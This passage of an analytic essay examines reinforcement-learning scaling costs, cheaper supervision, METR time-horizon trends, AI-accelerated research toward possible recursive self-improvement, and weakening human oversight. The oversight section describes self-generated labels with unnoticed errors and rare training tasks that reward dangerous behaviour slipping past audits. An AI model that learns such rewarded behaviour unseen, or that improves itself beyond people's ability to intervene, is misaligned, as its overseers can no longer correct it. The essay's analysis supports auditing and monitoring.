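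Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence is thin because OpenAI's charts have few points and no numbers on the horizontal axis. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one study it cites, an improved method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each increase in computation, though at a much smaller scale. Ord's explanation is also incomplete. If reinforcement learning learned 10,000 times less from each unit of computation, its curve would shift to the right but stay just as steep. The slope would be shallower only if the disadvantage grew during training, which could happen if rollouts kept getting longer.

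Ord was right that scaling would become more expensive. Reflection AI, for example, used more GPU-hours for Beam's reinforcement learning than for its pretraining. But models have still improved quickly since October 2025.

Free labels would do little to reduce the cost of computation, since Wang and colleagues' one-problem and 1,209-problem runs used the same number of rollouts. In mathematics and code, where tasks and checks are already cheap, computation is probably the main limit. Computation also matters in open-ended work, especially on long tasks where an agent writes a million tokens for one reward. A small developer can avoid much of the expense by distilling from a frontier model that someone else paid to train. SemiAnalysis favours distillation over reinforcement learning for small models, and Fu and colleagues' one-problem comparison is consistent with this.

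### The base model

Two models with almost the same starting score can gain very different amounts from training on the same labeled problem. Training on the wind-pressure problem roughly doubled Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score but added only 1.5 points to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's. If what a model learned before reinforcement learning limits how much it can gain, cheaper supervision will mostly help developers use existing ability sooner.

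It would also make the supply of pretraining text important again. The Next Web cites an Epoch AI projection that developers will use up the stock of public human text, about 300 trillion tokens, sometime between 2026 and 2032.

In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord suggests that replacing pretraining with reinforcement learning will make progress narrower. Pretraining on everything people write about improved thousands of skills that no developer had in mind, while reinforcement learning mainly improves the skills that developers choose to train. Similarly, Google DeepMind found that training its Atari agents on one game usually impeded learning another. The transfer tests on language models are too small, and too affected by answer format, to show whether Ord is right about current systems.

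This limit would affect mathematics and code least, because pretraining already gives models a good start in both and developers choose to train on them. In open-ended work, skills that nobody trains directly might no longer improve as a side effect of scaling. A small developer has to use a base model as released, so its choice of open model may matter more than its labels.

### Measured trends

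The best-known measure of the pace of progress is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that it doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

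The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in those human times could still make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

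Models do worse on METR's tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. We would expect this if reliable checks were the main limit. But companies have also trained models much more on code, which could produce the same gap.

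Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, although computation remains "perhaps the most important resource" for research. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by Epoch AI in September 2026, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Epoch AI's earlier reply to Ord put the rate at very roughly 5 to 10-fold and gave an example in which the savings came from using fewer tokens. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December, but the cost fell only about threefold because each token from the newer model cost more.

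None of these trends isolates sample efficiency, because a new model usually changes several things at once. If a capability measure rises tenfold, computation might account for a factor of 2, tasks for 5 and cheaper supervision for nothing, but the factors could equally be 2, 2.5 and 2. Falling prices also reflect better chips, distillation and shorter answers. The loss curve in Kaplan's article can't show what cheaper supervision adds during reinforcement learning at all, because pretraining loss measures a model before that stage.

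To isolate the effect of labels, a developer would have to train one base model several times with the same computation and tasks, changing only the labels. Wang, Lu and colleagues made a similar comparison of majority votes, partial labels and full labels, but their largest model had 8 billion parameters. No company appears to have published one for a frontier model.

AI's own contribution to research complicates the trends further. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study which found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research and saw no bottleneck that would stop it. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found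 most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Even if today's methods don't improve, faster research could remove a data bottleneck if AI researchers found more efficient methods. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* predicts that a shortage of data will slow, but not stop, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research. In its scenario, continued scaling first brings AI up to the level of people at AI research. AI then gets better at that research very rapidly inside data centres, and only later becomes expert in thousands of other fields by learning from data about each. The second stage depends on AI research being easy enough to practise and check. Writing and testing code is easy enough, but designing a useful evaluation evidently isn't yet.

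### A bet on needing less data

Investors are funding the possibility of much more efficient training. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, reports that Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco startup, raised $1 billion in October 2026 at four times its January valuation. The company aims to train models with less data and computation, and has no product yet.

The valuation is evidence of what investors think success would be worth, not of whether the method works. Investors are also betting on work that doesn't depend on sample efficiency. The company is rewriting the software that runs Nvidia's chips, and co-founder Asher Spector said that getting 10% more performance from each chip would be very valuable by itself.

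### Oversight and forecasting

Cheaper supervision also gives people one less occasion to look at what a model is learning. The SQL experts found the errors in Zhu and colleagues' training examples because somebody paid them to read each one. When a model writes its own tasks and labels, similar errors can go unnoticed. In R-Zero, the Solver's score was still rising when about half of the votes it learned from were wrong. Huang and colleagues found out how many were wrong only by having another model label a sample.

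Audits can use far fewer labels than training does. Checking $n$ randomly chosen problems estimates the accuracy of the labels with a margin of error of at most about $0.98/\sqrt{n}$, so 400 problems are enough for a margin of 5 percentage points, however large the training set is. An audit of this size would catch a decline like R-Zero's, but it would often miss rare faults. If one task in 1,000 rewarded something dangerous, a random sample of 400 would contain no such task 67% of the time. Developers would need to look for rare faults deliberately, for example by reading the rollouts that earned unusually high rewards.

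Human labels give people only partial oversight. An answer key for mathematics lets them check the result, but DeepSeek's model could use any method to reach it. People lose more oversight when they also stop choosing the tasks, or when agents learn from long stretches of work in the world. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that such agents give people fewer chances to intervene and may be harder to interpret. They hope developers will correct a bad reward when people show concern, but this requires people to notice the harm early enough to correct it.

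Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing figures on how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computation. The share of training tasks and graders that a person has reviewed would also be useful, because a company can monitor an agent's actions closely without knowing what the agent was rewarded for in training.

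Forecasts based on the supply of data become less reliable for a similar reason. If models can generate useful practice with a checker, the projection that public text will run out by 2032 may be accurate but still a poor guide to when progress will slow. Spending on human labels could also fall while capabilities rise. Forecasters can't simply use training computation instead. Kaplan says that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations in training, and that public estimates have typically been too high.
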